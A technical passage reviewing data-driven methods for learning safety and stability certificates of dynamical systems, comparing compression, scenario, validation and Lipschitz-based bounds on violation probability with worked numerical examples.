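The algorithm trains the network and builds the compression set C at the same time. The loss of a trajectory measures how badly the current function breaks the conditions along that trajectory.

1. The algorithm starts from weights that do not depend on the data, with C empty. It adjusts the weights until the conditions on states hold at the generated points.
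2. It puts the trajectory with the largest loss into C and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces this loss.
3. At each later step, it takes the worst trajectory in C and computes the gradient of its loss. It then compares this gradient with those of all trajectories whose loss is at least as large.
4. If one of them has a non-zero gradient whose inner product with the first is zero or negative, then improving C's worst trajectory would not help that one. The algorithm adds it to C and takes a step to reduce its loss. If there are several, it picks the worst. If there are none, it takes a step for the worst trajectory already in C.
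5. It stops when the worst loss within C no longer improves by more than a tolerance, and finally adds the worst trajectory of the whole data set.

An example with a single weight θ, starting at 0, shows why so few trajectories enter C. Let trajectory a have loss max(0, 6 − θ) and trajectory b have loss max(0, 7 − 2θ), and let every other trajectory have a smaller loss that also shrinks as θ grows. Trajectory b has the largest loss at the start, so it enters C. Once θ passes 1, a has the larger loss, but it does not enter because steps that reduce b's loss also reduce a's. At θ = 3.5, b's loss and gradient are both zero, so a enters. At θ = 6 both losses are zero, and training on a and b alone would have produced the same sequence of weights.

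This argument depends on the stopping rule. In the preprint, the algorithm measured progress on the whole data set, so a second run on C alone could stop at a different step and return different weights. The journal version fixes this by measuring progress on C only. As printed, however, the rule compares the lowest loss so far with the previous lowest, and would stop the run in the example as soon as a is added, because a's loss is larger than b's. The run that Rickard and colleagues illustrate continues through several such additions, so anyone implementing the method probably needs a rule that waits longer before stopping.

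Training may end with some trajectories still violating the conditions. A second algorithm then moves all of C from the data to a set R of discarded trajectories and restarts the first algorithm from the current weights. It repeats this until the loss on the remaining trajectories is zero, meaning that the certificate satisfies the conditions on all of them. The discarded trajectories influenced the weights, so they all count towards the compression set, and each round increases ε. In the worst case, the algorithm discards every trajectory and ε = 1.

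### Turning the size of the set into ε

An elementary argument shows why a small compression set gives a small ε. A certificate computed from k trajectories chosen in advance is independent of the other N − k. If its violation probability exceeds ε, it therefore satisfies the conditions on all of those with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k trajectories, and the compression set has N possible sizes below N. If ε is chosen for each k so that C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) ≤ β/N, the confidence is at least 1 − β whichever trajectories form the set. For N = 1,000, β = 10⁻⁵ and k = 20, this gives ε = 0.110.

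Rickard and colleagues use a sharper theorem, which bounds the probability that one more trajectory would change the compression set. A new trajectory that violates the conditions would force the algorithm to change the certificate, and hence the set, so the same bound covers the violation probability. The theorem defines ε as the solution between k/N and 1 of

(β/2N) Σ₁ + (β/6N) Σ₂ = 1.

Both sums add up the terms [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^(m−N), with m running from k to N − 1 in Σ₁ and from N + 1 to 4N in Σ₂. For the set sizes that occur in practice, the second sum is negligible and the equation is very nearly

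C(N, k) ε^(k+1) (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β/2N.

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, it gives these bounds:

| Trajectories in the compression set | ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.158 |
| 300 | 0.382 |

The formula for ε includes neither the number of weights nor the dimension of the state. But the engineer can compute ε only after training, because nobody knows beforehand how many trajectories the algorithm will need.

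The theorem also requires the algorithm to have two properties. First, if a subset does not reproduce the result of a larger data set, adding another trajectory to the larger set must not make the subset sufficient to reproduce the new result. Second, if a compression set remains one when any one of several new trajectories is added to the data, it must remain one when all of them are added together. Rickard and colleagues prove both properties for their two algorithms, provided the starting weights do not depend on the data. There is no such proof for ordinary training on random batches, so an engineer can't train a network in the usual way and then extract a compression set from the result.

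### What the experiments found

The main test system, run for 100 steps, is the two-dimensional linear one that the earlier row of constraints came from. Rickard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of five units for three properties: reaching a goal set, avoiding an unsafe set, and doing both. They used 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵ and averaged over five repetitions. The bounds differ somewhat from those in the preprint.

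| Property | ε, preprint | ε, journal | Failures on new trajectories | Computing time, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0.026 | 0.026 | none | 4.6 hours |
| Safety | 0.044 | 0.052 | none | 2.2 hours |
| Reach-while-avoid | 0.035 | 0.037 | none | 5.6 hours |

By the equation above, the journal's average ε corresponds to a compression set of about 20 trajectories for safety and four or five for reachability. The results vary a good deal between repetitions. For reach-while-avoid, the standard deviation of ε is 0.021, more than half the average.

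Most of the computing time goes into discarding. On an eight-dimensional system whose trajectories stay well away from the unsafe set, the first algorithm alone found a safety certificate in 0.27 seconds, with ε = 0.019. That system's network has 211 weights, four times as many as the network for the two-dimensional problem. The difficulty of separating the trajectories from the unsafe set therefore mattered more in these tests than the dimension or the size of the network.

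A harder test enlarges the unsafe set so that some trajectories enter it. No function can satisfy the conditions on those trajectories, so the algorithm has to discard them. In the journal version, ε was 0.388 after five hours of computing, and 1.1% of new trajectories entered the unsafe set. In the preprint, the figures are 0.387 and 1.3%.

A bound of 0.388 corresponds to a compression set of about 306 trajectories, although only about 11 in 1,000 are unsafe. The algorithm discards whole compression sets, which evidently include many safe trajectories. The certificate's conditions may also fail on more than 1.1% of trajectories, because that figure counts only those that entered the unsafe set, while ε bounds how often the conditions fail, which can happen on safe trajectories too. Rickard and colleagues do not report how often the certificate itself failed in this test, so we cannot tell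 how loose the bound is.

### Testing trajectories without a certificate

The engineer can also use the same 1,000 trajectories to test safety directly, by checking whether each one enters the unsafe set, counting the failures and applying the binomial formula. In Rickard and colleagues' own comparison, the direct test took seconds and gave ε = 0.018 for all three properties on the main system, and 0.042 for the partly unsafe one, compared with 0.388 for the certificate.

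The preprint gives two different values of the direct bound for the main system, 0.01825 in the text and 0.011 in the table. Both follow from the test with no failures among 1,000 trajectories, but the larger uses β/N in place of β. The journal version uses β/N throughout. This is valid but unnecessarily cautious, because the binomial formula already holds with confidence 1 − β whatever the number of failures. The preprint's 0.011, and its 0.038 for the partly unsafe system, are therefore also valid bounds.

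We can't expect a certificate to give a better bound on the probability of an unsafe trajectory than direct testing with the same data. Every trajectory that enters the unsafe set must break a certificate condition, so the conditions fail at least as often as the system becomes unsafe. The certificate's bound also gets looser as the compression set grows. An engineer who only wants to know how often a 100-step run becomes unsafe has no reason to spend hours training a network.

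The argument for learning a certificate is that the engineer can use the function afterwards. Rickard and colleagues suggest using it to design controllers, which they leave for future work. An operator can evaluate V during a run to see whether the state is approaching the unsafe level, whereas the direct test yields only a number. A certificate can also be the starting point for a proof about every state, using Lipschitz constants or a verifier. The paper's experiments include none of these uses, so the advantage is plausible but untested there.

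### Keeping some data for validation

One can also bound a trained network's failure probability by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Rickard and colleagues mention this option in one sentence and describe the need for separate samples as a drawback. On their own figures, the drawback looks small. Training on 500 trajectories and testing on the other 500 gives ε = 0.023 at β = 10⁻⁵ if no test trajectory fails, which is better than all three bounds on the main system. The certificates for that system had no observed failures on new trajectories, so a test without failures seems likely, provided that 500 trajectories are enough to train an equally good network.

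Validation also works with any training method, including random batches, and with networks of any size. It doesn't require discarding trajectories until the loss is zero, because the binomial formula accounts for a few failures on test trajectories. In the partly unsafe problem, a certificate that failed on 13 of 1,000 test trajectories would get ε = 0.036, although nobody knows whether training could produce one that good.

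Compression gives a tighter bound than an even split between training and validation when the compression set contains at most three trajectories. This happened on a four-dimensional system, where Rickard and colleagues report ε = 0.02039, the value for a set of two. Compression also makes sense when trajectories are so hard to obtain that the engineer wants to train on all of them. Otherwise, validation is simpler and its bound is often at least as tight.

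For a convex scenario program, it is less clear whether to test the solution on fresh samples. The solver pushes the solution against the sampled constraints, so a fresh test will usually find some failures. On average over repeated data collection, the solution's violation probability is at most d/(N + 1). In the example of Kong and colleagues, with d = 18 and N = 100,000, up to about 18 failures in another 100,000 samples would be normal. With 18 failures, the binomial formula would give ε = 0.00058, slightly worse than the 0.00056 that the program provides without a test.

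### Trajectories in continuous time

A computer stores a continuous trajectory only at a finite number of times, and the certificate's conditions might fail between them. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close this gap with an extra margin. In continuous time, the finite-horizon condition keeps the derivative of B along the trajectory below 1/T of the gap between its initial and unsafe levels. They replace the derivative by the average rate of change between stored times and lower the limit by

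t̄ M_f (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest interval between stored times, M_f is the highest speed of the state, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. M_B bounds the gradient of B, and L_B is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. During one interval the state moves by at most t̄ M_f, and the derivative of B changes by at most M_B L_f + M_f L_B per unit of distance, so the product of these two bounds limits how far the derivative can differ from its average. With the margin, the ε for stored trajectories also holds for continuous ones.

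The margin can be large. For t̄ = 0.01, M_f = 2, M_B = 1, L_f = 3 and L_B = 2, it is 0.14. If the gap is 1.25 and T = 10, the original condition lets B rise at a rate of up to 0.125, but the tightened one requires B to fall at a rate of more than 0.015. Storing the state twice as often halves the margin. Since the margin depends on B, the engineer has to recompute it as the weights change during training, or bound it over all weights that the training may use.

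On a two-dimensional jet-engine model, Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.015 with 99% confidence from 1,000 trajectories, in about six minutes. Unlike the discrete-time method, this one needs Lipschitz constants, which they estimated. If an estimate is too low, the margin is too small and the conditions may fail between stored times, an error that neither ε nor β accounts for.

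## What a small violation probability means for trajectories

A bound computed from sampled states limits the share of X on which the certificate conditions fail. Engineers usually want the probability that a run becomes unsafe. No general rule converts the bound into this probability, because the dynamics can carry every run into the small set where the conditions fail.

### A system in which every run becomes unsafe

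Let the state be a number between 0 and 1. The system starts in [0, 0.1], and states of 0.9 or above are unsafe. At each step the distance to 0.4 halves, so f(x) = 0.4 + (x − 0.4)/2, except that the system jumps to 0.95 from any state within 0.0005 of 0.4.

The candidate barrier is B(x) = x − 0.7, which is at most −0.6 on the initial set and at least 0.2 on the unsafe set. The successor condition is that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(f(x)) ≤ 0. If this held everywhere, a run starting in the initial set would keep B ≤ 0 and never reach the unsafe set. Every state at or below 0.7 moves to 0.55 or less unless it lies in the exceptional interval between 0.3995 and 0.4005. The conditions therefore fail only in that interval, on 0.1% of uniformly drawn states.

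A run from 0 starts at distance 0.4 from the centre of that interval, and a run from 0.1 starts at distance 0.3. Each step halves the distance. After nine steps the distances are about 0.00078 and 0.00059, both outside the interval, and after ten they are about 0.00039 and 0.00029, both inside. All other initial states lie between these two, so every run is in the interval at step 10 and at 0.95 at step 11. Each run then moves to 0.675, approaches 0.4 again, and returns to 0.95 every twelve steps.

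The statistical bound can be correct even though this system is unsafe from every initial state. Suppose an engineer fixes B and then tests it on 2,301 uniformly drawn states. If none fails, the binomial formula bounds the violation probability by ε = 0.002 with 99% confidence. The true violation probability is 0.001, so this bound is correct, and all the samples pass in about one such test in ten.

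A smaller ε does not help much either. If the interval is a thousand times narrower, the violation probability is one in a million, but every run still enters the interval, at step 20 instead of step 10.

The same thing can happen without the jump, which makes the example look artificial and which a modest Lipschitz constant would exclude. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) describes a linear system that multiplies one coordinate by 0.14 and the other by 1.35 at every step. If the candidate Lyapunov function is the squared distance from the origin, it rises in about 47% of directions, but the paper points out that a different growth factor can make this share as small as we like. With 1.0001 in place of 1.35, the function rises in only 0.9% of directions. Almost every trajectory still diverges, because the second coordinate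 grows without limit unless it starts at exactly zero.

### From sampled states to visited states

What does follow from ε depends on how the states that runs visit compare with the states that the engineer sampled. Let p be the density of the sampling distribution and q_k the density of the state at step k, when the initial state is random. Suppose that q_k(x) ≤ c_k p(x) at every x, so that the system is nowhere more than c_k times as likely to be at step k as a sample is. Integrating both sides over the violating set gives

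P( x(k) is in the violating set ) ≤ c_k ε.

Adding these probabilities over the steps gives

P( the run meets the violating set by step T ) ≤ ε (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T).

A run that stays in X and has not met the violating set by step T is still safe at step T + 1, so the bound on the probability of meeting that set by step T also bounds the probability of an unsafe run through step T + 1. Because ε comes from random data, this bound holds with confidence 1 − β.

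In the example, let the initial state be uniform on [0, 0.1]. Its density is 10, compared with 1 for uniform samples from [0, 1]. Each halving squeezes the same probability into half the width and doubles the density, so c_k = 10·2ᵏ. With ε = 0.001, the results are:

| Step k | c_k | Bound on having met the violating set | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.07 | 0 |
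| 4 | 160 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 6 | 640 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20.5 | 1 |

From step 6 onwards the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. It is pessimistic up to step 9, but ε and c_k alone cannot give a better bound, at least for a single step, because if the violating set lies where the density ratio is largest, the state falls into it with probability exactly c_k ε, as long as that is at most 1.

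*PAC One-Step Safety Certification* overlooks this ratio. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) bound the share of safe states from which a noisy system is too likely to leave the safe set in one step. They propose reapplying the result at every step, arguing that the share describes the safe set and does not depend on how the system moves through it. They conclude that the current state is probably a good one at any time, but concede that this does not guarantee every trajectory. Their premise is correct, but the conclusion also requires the current state to be distributed roughly as the samples are. In the example, bad states make up about 0.11% of the safe states throughout, but the current state at step 10 is bad with probability 1.

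The density-ratio bound is useful when c_k stays small. If the dynamics leave the sampling distribution unchanged and the initial state is drawn from it, every c_k equals 1 and the bound is ε(T + 1). For ε = 10⁻⁶ and T = 1,000, the bound is about 0.001.

Noise can also keep c_k small, because it spreads the states out. Suppose each step of the example adds an independent disturbance, uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. The density of the state then cannot exceed 50 after the first step, so the bound for T = 10 is 510ε. This is still 0.51 for ε = 0.001, but it falls to about 0.005 if ε is a hundred times smaller. Without the noise, the same reduction in ε extends the useful bound only from step 5 to step 12.

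### Why stability makes the problem worse

When a smooth, invertible map shrinks volumes by some factor, it raises the density by the same factor. If each step halves every coordinate, c_k grows per step by a factor of 2 in one dimension and 256 in eight.

If all runs converge to an equilibrium, almost all of the state's probability eventually lies in any neighbourhood of that point, however small. Every run therefore eventually enters a violating set around the equilibrium, even if the set's volume is tiny. Uniform samples from X rarely land in such a small set, so the engineer has little data about the region where the system spends most of its time.

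An engineer who knows where the equilibrium is can choose a better sampling distribution. In the example, the engineer can pick a side of 0.4 at random and draw the distance from 0.4 so that its logarithm is uniform between ln 0.0001 and ln 0.4. Each halving of the distance within this range is then equally likely to contain a sample, and c_k stays below 67 for the first ten steps. About one sample in five falls into the exceptional interval, so even a small test would expose it. However, this method requires a smallest distance and never samples points closer to the equilibrium than that.

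### When a small violating set is harmless

Some systems cannot exploit a small failure of the conditions, because they have to pass through the violating set quickly. In *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) prove a result of this kind for continuous time. They consider a ring-shaped region c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ around the equilibrium and call a state bad if V does not fall there at a relative rate of at least a, that is, if V̇ ≥ −aV. They assume that:

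- the dynamics and the gradient of V have Lipschitz constants;
- the state never stands still in the ring;
- V nowhere rises at a rate of ac₁ or more;
- each connected bad region has a volume below a threshold, which the other constants determine.

Every solution that starts slightly inside the outer level then stays inside it, and V eventually falls to slightly above c₁ and remains there.

The proof bounds how long a solution can spend where V is rising. Because V̇ changes gradually, any state at which V rises is surrounded by a ball of bad states, with a radius that follows from the Lipschitz constants. As the solution moves, a disc of that radius sweeps out a tube that lies entirely inside the bad region. The tube's volume is its cross-section times its length, provided it does not overlap itself. The minimum speed and the Lipschitz constant rule out overlaps in a small region, since they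 limit how sharply the path can bend. A region of small volume therefore has room only for a short tube, which the solution travels through in a short time. V is falling when the solution enters and leaves this part of the region, and the time in between is too short for a net gain.

Liu and his co-authors test the theorem on a two-dimensional system that spirals towards the origin, with V equal to the squared distance. V falls at relative rate 2 except in a disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.8 from the origin, where it can rise. On the ring between distances 0.7 and 1, their definitions give a permitted area of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, and the disc has an area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴. The theorem therefore applies and brings solutions to within about 0.715 of the origin. (The paper prints 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.704, neither of which follows from its own formulas, but the conclusion is the same.)

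State samples suit this theorem because a bound on the total violating share also bounds the volume of every connected piece. The permitted area is about 0.024% of the ring. To establish a bound that small for a fixed V with 99% confidence, an engineer would need about 19,100 uniformly drawn states without a failure, each with a measurement of the state's velocity. They would also need the Lipschitz constants, the minimum speed and the maximum growth rate of V, which ε does not determine. The permitted area is also conservative, because the ball in the proof has a radius of about 0.002, a fifth of the actual disc's.

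The argument needs the assumption that the velocity is nonzero throughout the ring. If the velocity were zero at some state in a bad region, that state would be a second equilibrium, and a solution starting there would never leave. The ring excludes the original equilibrium because the velocity is zero there too. Liu and colleagues also prove convergence to the equilibrium itself by repeating the argument on ever smaller rings. The permitted volume shrinks to zero with the rings, so no single positive ε can establish the condition for all of them.

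The halving system falls outside the theorem because it jumps. A smooth, continuous-time counterpart of the diverging linear system also falls outside it. V rises on only a small share of that system's states, but the theorem's bad set also includes states where V decreases slowly, and this larger set is never small enough for the theorem to apply.

### Switched linear systems

For switched linear systems, symmetry is enough to turn a bound on sampled states into a bound on stability. A switched linear system has several matrices, called modes, and multiplies the state by one of them at each step. Kenanian and colleagues assume that the engineer knows only the number of modes and the dimension, not the matrices or which mode is active. The system is stable under every switching sequence exactly when its joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence can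 produce, is below 1.

The method searches for a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx and the smallest factor g such that V(successor) ≤ g² V(x) at every sampled transition. As with the earlier scenario programs, the theory of convex programs bounds the violation probability. Two properties of linear maps then extend the result from single transitions to whole trajectories.

The first is scaling. If the state doubles, its successor under the same mode doubles too, so a transition observed at distance 1 also determines the transitions at distances 0.001 and 1,000 in the same direction. Sampling directions on the unit sphere is therefore enough. A violating set can no longer lie only near the equilibrium, because it covers the same share of directions at every distance.

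The second is that linear maps preserve averages, so the successor of the midpoint between two states is the midpoint of their successors. Suppose for simplicity that V is the squared distance from the origin and that the system maps every state on the unit sphere to within g of the origin, except for states in two small opposite caps. Averages of the states outside the caps fill a ball of some radius δ slightly below 1, and by linearity the system maps this ball to within g of the origin too. Scaling the ball up to radius 1 shows that no state's distance from the origin grows by more than a factor g/δ. Among all violating sets of a given size, two opposite caps give the smallest δ, so the bound holds wherever the violations are.

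In two dimensions, if a share v of all directions violates the condition, then δ = cos(πv/2). For g = 0.95 and v = 0.1, the growth factor is at most 0.962, so the system is stable even if one direction in ten violates the condition. For the linear system with the factor 1.0001, g = 1 and v = 0.0091, and the bound is 1.000102, just above the true value. Because the bound exceeds 1, it does not certify stability, and the system is in fact unstable.

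The bound weakens as the dimension grows, because a cap covering the same share of the sphere reaches closer to the centre. A share of 1% gives δ = 0.9999 in two dimensions but 0.959 in four. Two corrections weaken the bound further. A direction may fail under only one of m modes, so the share of bad directions can be m times the violation probability. If P stretches space unevenly, the share has to increase again to allow for the distortion.

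On a four-dimensional system with six modes and a joint spectral radius of about 0.918, Kenanian and colleagues needed 5,820 transitions to obtain an upper bound below 1 at 95% confidence. Their formula gives ε ≈ 0.0029 for that many samples, and the six modes raise it to 0.0175. In 10,000 random test cases, the bound was at or above the true value 99.2% of the time, more often than the promised 95%. Infinite bounds may account for part of the difference, since they count as correct and the method returns them when there are too few data, as it always does with 30 samples in seven dimensions.

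Some stable switched systems have no common quadratic Lyapunov function. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) therefore extends the method to sum-of-squares polynomials. *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions* (Banse, Wang and Jungers, 2022) uses several Lyapunov functions at once for systems in which an automaton restricts the order of the modes. Both extensions still assume that each mode is linear, which finite data from a black box cannot confirm.

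### Sampling whole trajectories

If each sample is a whole trajectory, as in the compression bound of Rickard and colleagues, the calculation doesn't need the density ratio. If the engineer draws the initial states from the distribution of interest, the states at step k have density q_k, and ε directly bounds the probability of an unsafe run. In the halving system, every sampled trajectory of 11 steps or more contains the jump, so the engineer sees the problem in the first one.

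In an earlier example, the state-level violation probability was 0.012 and the trajectory-level probability was zero. For the halving system, they are 0.001 and 1, so neither probability bounds the other.

*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability that a trajectory from a random initial state ever violates the decrease condition of a learned Lyapunov function. The paper proves that if the function satisfies the condition with a fixed margin on all n training trajectories, this probability falls roughly as k/n, where k is the number of parameters. The result covers smooth neural networks with all weights trained, provided the trajectories stay in a bounded region. Because the bound contains an unspecified constant, it gives a rate but not a numerical value of ε. The paper gets numerical values from test trajectories or, for convex problems,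 from the scenario bound.

Boffi and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot recovering its stance after a random push. They tested it on 10,000 new trajectories, counting a trajectory as a failure if the function did not decrease as required at any of 199 steps. Over 30 trials, the median upper bound on the failure probability was 1.11% at 99% confidence. When they instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for validation, the median bound was 1.99%.

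They also trained a function on 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum and used it to build an adaptive controller. The controller kept the pendulum near its equilibrium under an unknown oscillating disturbance, which drove the pendulum far away without the adaptation. This supports the argument that a certificate is useful for more than giving a probability, which direct testing also provides. However, the experiment only shows good performance and does not prove anything about the controller.

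Boffi and colleagues go on to convert the trajectory-level error into a statement about a whole region. They assume incremental stability, which means that two trajectories that start close together stay close, within a known function of their initial distance. If the violating initial states have a small total volume, they cannot fill a ball of more than a certain radius r, so every initial state at least r from the boundary of X has a good one within about that distance. Its trajectory stays near a trajectory on which V decreases, and V therefore decreases along it too, at a slightly lower rate, except in a ball around the equilibrium. (The printed definition of the violating set lacks a minus sign and would count only trajectories on which V grows quickly.)

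The radius r is proportional to the p-th root of ε in p dimensions. If X is the unit ball, ε = 0.001 gives r ≈ 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.32 in six. Halving the radius of the excluded ball around the equilibrium takes about 16 times as many trajectories in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in six. Boffi and colleagues consider this exponential growth with dimension unavoidable without more assumptions about the system.

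Incremental stability, which the theorem assumes, already implies that every trajectory stays near the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is itself a trajectory. If the distance between trajectories also shrinks to zero, they all converge to the equilibrium. The theorem adds that the learned V is a valid Lyapunov function on most of the region, which matters if a controller will use V.

*Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) extends the trajectory-level bound to certificates that must hold under the worst perturbation from a given set. The extension requires the perturbed trajectories to stay in a bounded region as well.

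### Other starting points and longer horizons

A trajectory-level ε still refers to one distribution of initial states. If that distribution changes so that no initial state is more than c times as likely as before, the new violation probability is at most cε. The density-ratio argument applies only to the initial state, so this factor does not grow with the number of steps, unlike the earlier sum. If certain pushes became up to five times as frequent as in the tests, the robot's bound would rise from 1.11% to 5.55%. There is no bound for pushes outside the tested range. There is also none for a machine that always starts from exactly the same state, because a single state has probability zero under a continuous sampling distribution and may be one of the violations.

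The finite horizon limits the guarantee more severely. If the engineer records the halving system for only ten steps, all runs end inside the exceptional interval, but none of the recorded transitions starts there, so every condition holds. For the fixed B, 1,000 such trajectories give ε = 0.0046 with 99% confidence. This bound is correct for ten-step runs, but every run becomes unsafe at the eleventh step.

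Applying a ten-step guarantee twice does not produce a twenty-step guarantee, because the second application would start from the states at step 10, which have a different distribution from the initial states. In the example, the two distributions don't overlap, so the density ratio is infinite.

Wang and Jungers address unlimited horizons in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019). They start from almost-invariant sets, which lose at most a share ε of their states in one step, measured by uniform sampling. For the halving system, [0, 0.7] is almost invariant with ε = 0.001, although every state in it eventually leaves. Their stronger result uses whole trajectories. The engineer draws N initial states uniformly from X, follows each trajectory indefinitely, and notes the latest step at which any of them first leaves X. If (1 − ε)^N ≤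 β, then with confidence 1 − β, the states that first leave X after that step make up less than a share ε of X. For ε = β = 0.01, this again takes 459 trajectories. For [0, 0.7], the engineer would almost certainly record an exit at step 11 and correctly conclude that no state stays forever.

Nobody can follow a trajectory indefinitely, so Wang and Jungers treat one as permanent if it has stayed in X for a long time and its newest state is close to an earlier one. In the halving system, a run from the initial set moves by less than 0.002 at step 8. With a horizon of eight steps and a tolerance of 0.002, this run would count as permanent three steps before it jumps to 0.95.

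## Extending sampled checks to every state with Lipschitz constants

A small violating set can lie between samples only if the certificate conditions change quickly from one state to the next. A Lipschitz constant limits that rate of change, so a large enough margin at the samples can ensure that the conditions hold at every state in X.

### Covering the region with a grid

Write a certificate condition as g(x) ≤ 0. For the successor condition with an allowed rise of c per step, g(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x) − c. Suppose that g has the Lipschitz constant L, so that

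|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

for all states x and y. Suppose also that every state lies within a distance r of a checked state, and that g is at most −m at every checked state, where m is the margin. For any state x, take a checked state y within r of it. Then

g(x) ≤ g(y) + L r ≤ −m + L r,

so the condition holds at x whenever m is at least L r.

If the engineer divides X into a grid of square cells of side s and checks their centres, then r = s/√2, because no state is further than that from a centre. The argument involves no probability, so it needs no ε or β. It also holds however the engineer found B, so the same grid points can be used for both fitting and checking. L is the only quantity that the data do not supply.

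If one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L_f, and B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then B(f(x)) has Lipschitz constant L_B L_f. The difference B(f(x)) − B(x) therefore has Lipschitz constant L = L_B(L_f + 1).

The argument cannot prove that a Lyapunov function V decreases at states very close to the equilibrium, because the decrease shrinks to zero there and falls below the margin the argument requires. For the earlier system f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³ and V(x) = x² on [−1, 1], the one-step decrease has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.74. A grid of 2,000 transitions has r = 0.0005, so the decrease has to be at least 0.00037 at the checked states. The decrease is about 0.75x² near the origin, so the grid proves it only for |x| above 0.023. Making the unproven interval ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many equally spaced points. Engineers therefore usually exclude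 a small ball around the equilibrium and analyse it separately, for example by linearising the dynamics.

### A two-dimensional example

Let X be the square [−2, 2]². The system starts within 0.5 of the origin, states at a distance of 1.5 or more are unsafe, and the horizon is ten steps. The true system halves both coordinates at every step. The engineer doesn't know this, but knows that successors stay in X and L_f is at most 1.5. These facts alone do not prove safety, even if the origin is known to be a fixed point, because they would allow a state to move from distance 0.5 to 0.75, 1.125 and then 1.69 in three steps.

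The program is the earlier one with the slack variable K, and the template is B(x) = b₀ + b(x₁² + x₂²), with b between 0 and 1. B is largest on the initial set at distance 0.5 from the origin and smallest on the unsafe set at distance 1.5, so the engineer can impose both state conditions exactly and needs samples only for the successor condition.

If the program imposed that condition at every state, the optimal K would be −2/13, or about −0.154, with b = 1, b₀ ≈ −0.40, λ ≈ 1.69 and c ≈ 0.154. With finitely many transitions the program has fewer constraints, so its optimal value K* is the same or slightly lower, and the margin at the samples is at least 2/13.

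The gradient of B has norm at most 2 × 2√2 ≈ 5.66, so L = 5.66 × 2.5 ≈ 14.1. The covering argument requires r ≤ 0.154/14.1 ≈ 0.0109, so each cell can be about 0.0154 wide. This gives 260 cells along each side of X, or 67,600 transitions. If every transition satisfies its constraint, B rises by at most c per step everywhere in X, and the system is safe for ten steps by the earlier finite-horizon argument.

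With a tighter constant, the check needs much less data. If the engineer knew that L_f was 0.5, L would be 8.49 and 156 cells per side would be enough, which requires 24,336 transitions.

### Random samples in place of a grid

Random samples do not come with a guaranteed r, since they may leave a gap anywhere. The random version of the argument replaces r with a statement about probabilities. Let G(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a fresh sample lands within r of a given state, valid for every state in X. It has to increase strictly with r. For uniform samples on the square, the worst state is a corner, where only a quarter of the disc lies inside X. Since the square has an area of 16,

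G(r) = (πr²/4)/16 = πr²/64.

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* gives the general formula for a box in n dimensions, where a fraction 1/2ⁿ of a ball centered at a corner lies inside the box.

The proof has three steps:

1. The scenario theorem says that, with confidence 1 − β, a fresh sample violates the program's constraints, slack included, with probability at most ε. In other words, g(x) > K* has probability at most ε.
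2. Suppose that g exceeds K* + L r at some state z. Then g exceeds K* throughout a ball around z with a radius slightly larger than r, because g cannot fall fast enough to get below K* inside it. This ball has a probability above G(r).
3. Choose r so that G(r) = ε, which we write as r = G⁻¹(ε). The ball in step 2 would then have a probability above ε, contradicting step 1. No such z exists, so g is at most K* + L G⁻¹(ε) at every state.

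The certificate conditions therefore hold everywhere if

K* + L G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

The final statement contains no ε because ε only limited the size of a violating ball, and the margin rules out every ball small enough to meet that limit. β remains because step 1 can fail when the samples miss an important region. β limits how often this failure happens, but the resulting error can be any size.

In the example, G⁻¹(ε) can be at most 0.0109, so ε has to be 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. The program has five decision variables (b₀, b, λ, c and K), and for β = 0.01 the sharper scenario bound requires about 2.0 million transitions, thirty times as many as the grid. With a simulator, which can start at any grid point, there is little reason to sample at random. An engineer who already has random samples can also compute their largest gap, at least in low dimensions, and use it as r in the grid argument, which removes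 the need for β.

A cheaper random method is to fit the certificate on a small data set and then test it on fresh samples. Kanamori and Takeda (2010), in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, show that the largest value of g over X is below the largest observed value plus δ, with confidence 1 − β, after

ln β / ln(1 − G(δ/L))

fresh samples. If the fitted function keeps its margin of 0.154 on the test samples, about 793,000 transitions are enough in the example. The formula doesn't contain the number of decision variables, so it also covers neural networks with all weights trained.

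### How the result reached barrier certificates

Kanamori and Takeda, who were not working on dynamical systems, objected that the scenario approach bounds how often a constraint fails but not by how much, even though a large violation can do more harm than a small one. They proved that a small violation probability implies a small worst-case violation when the constraint has a Lipschitz constant. In one of their examples, with ten decision variables, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and samples from a three-dimensional unit ball, 18,779 samples limit the violation probability to 0.001 and the worst violation to 0.135. When the ball is twenty-dimensional, the same number of samples limits the worst violation only to 0.833.

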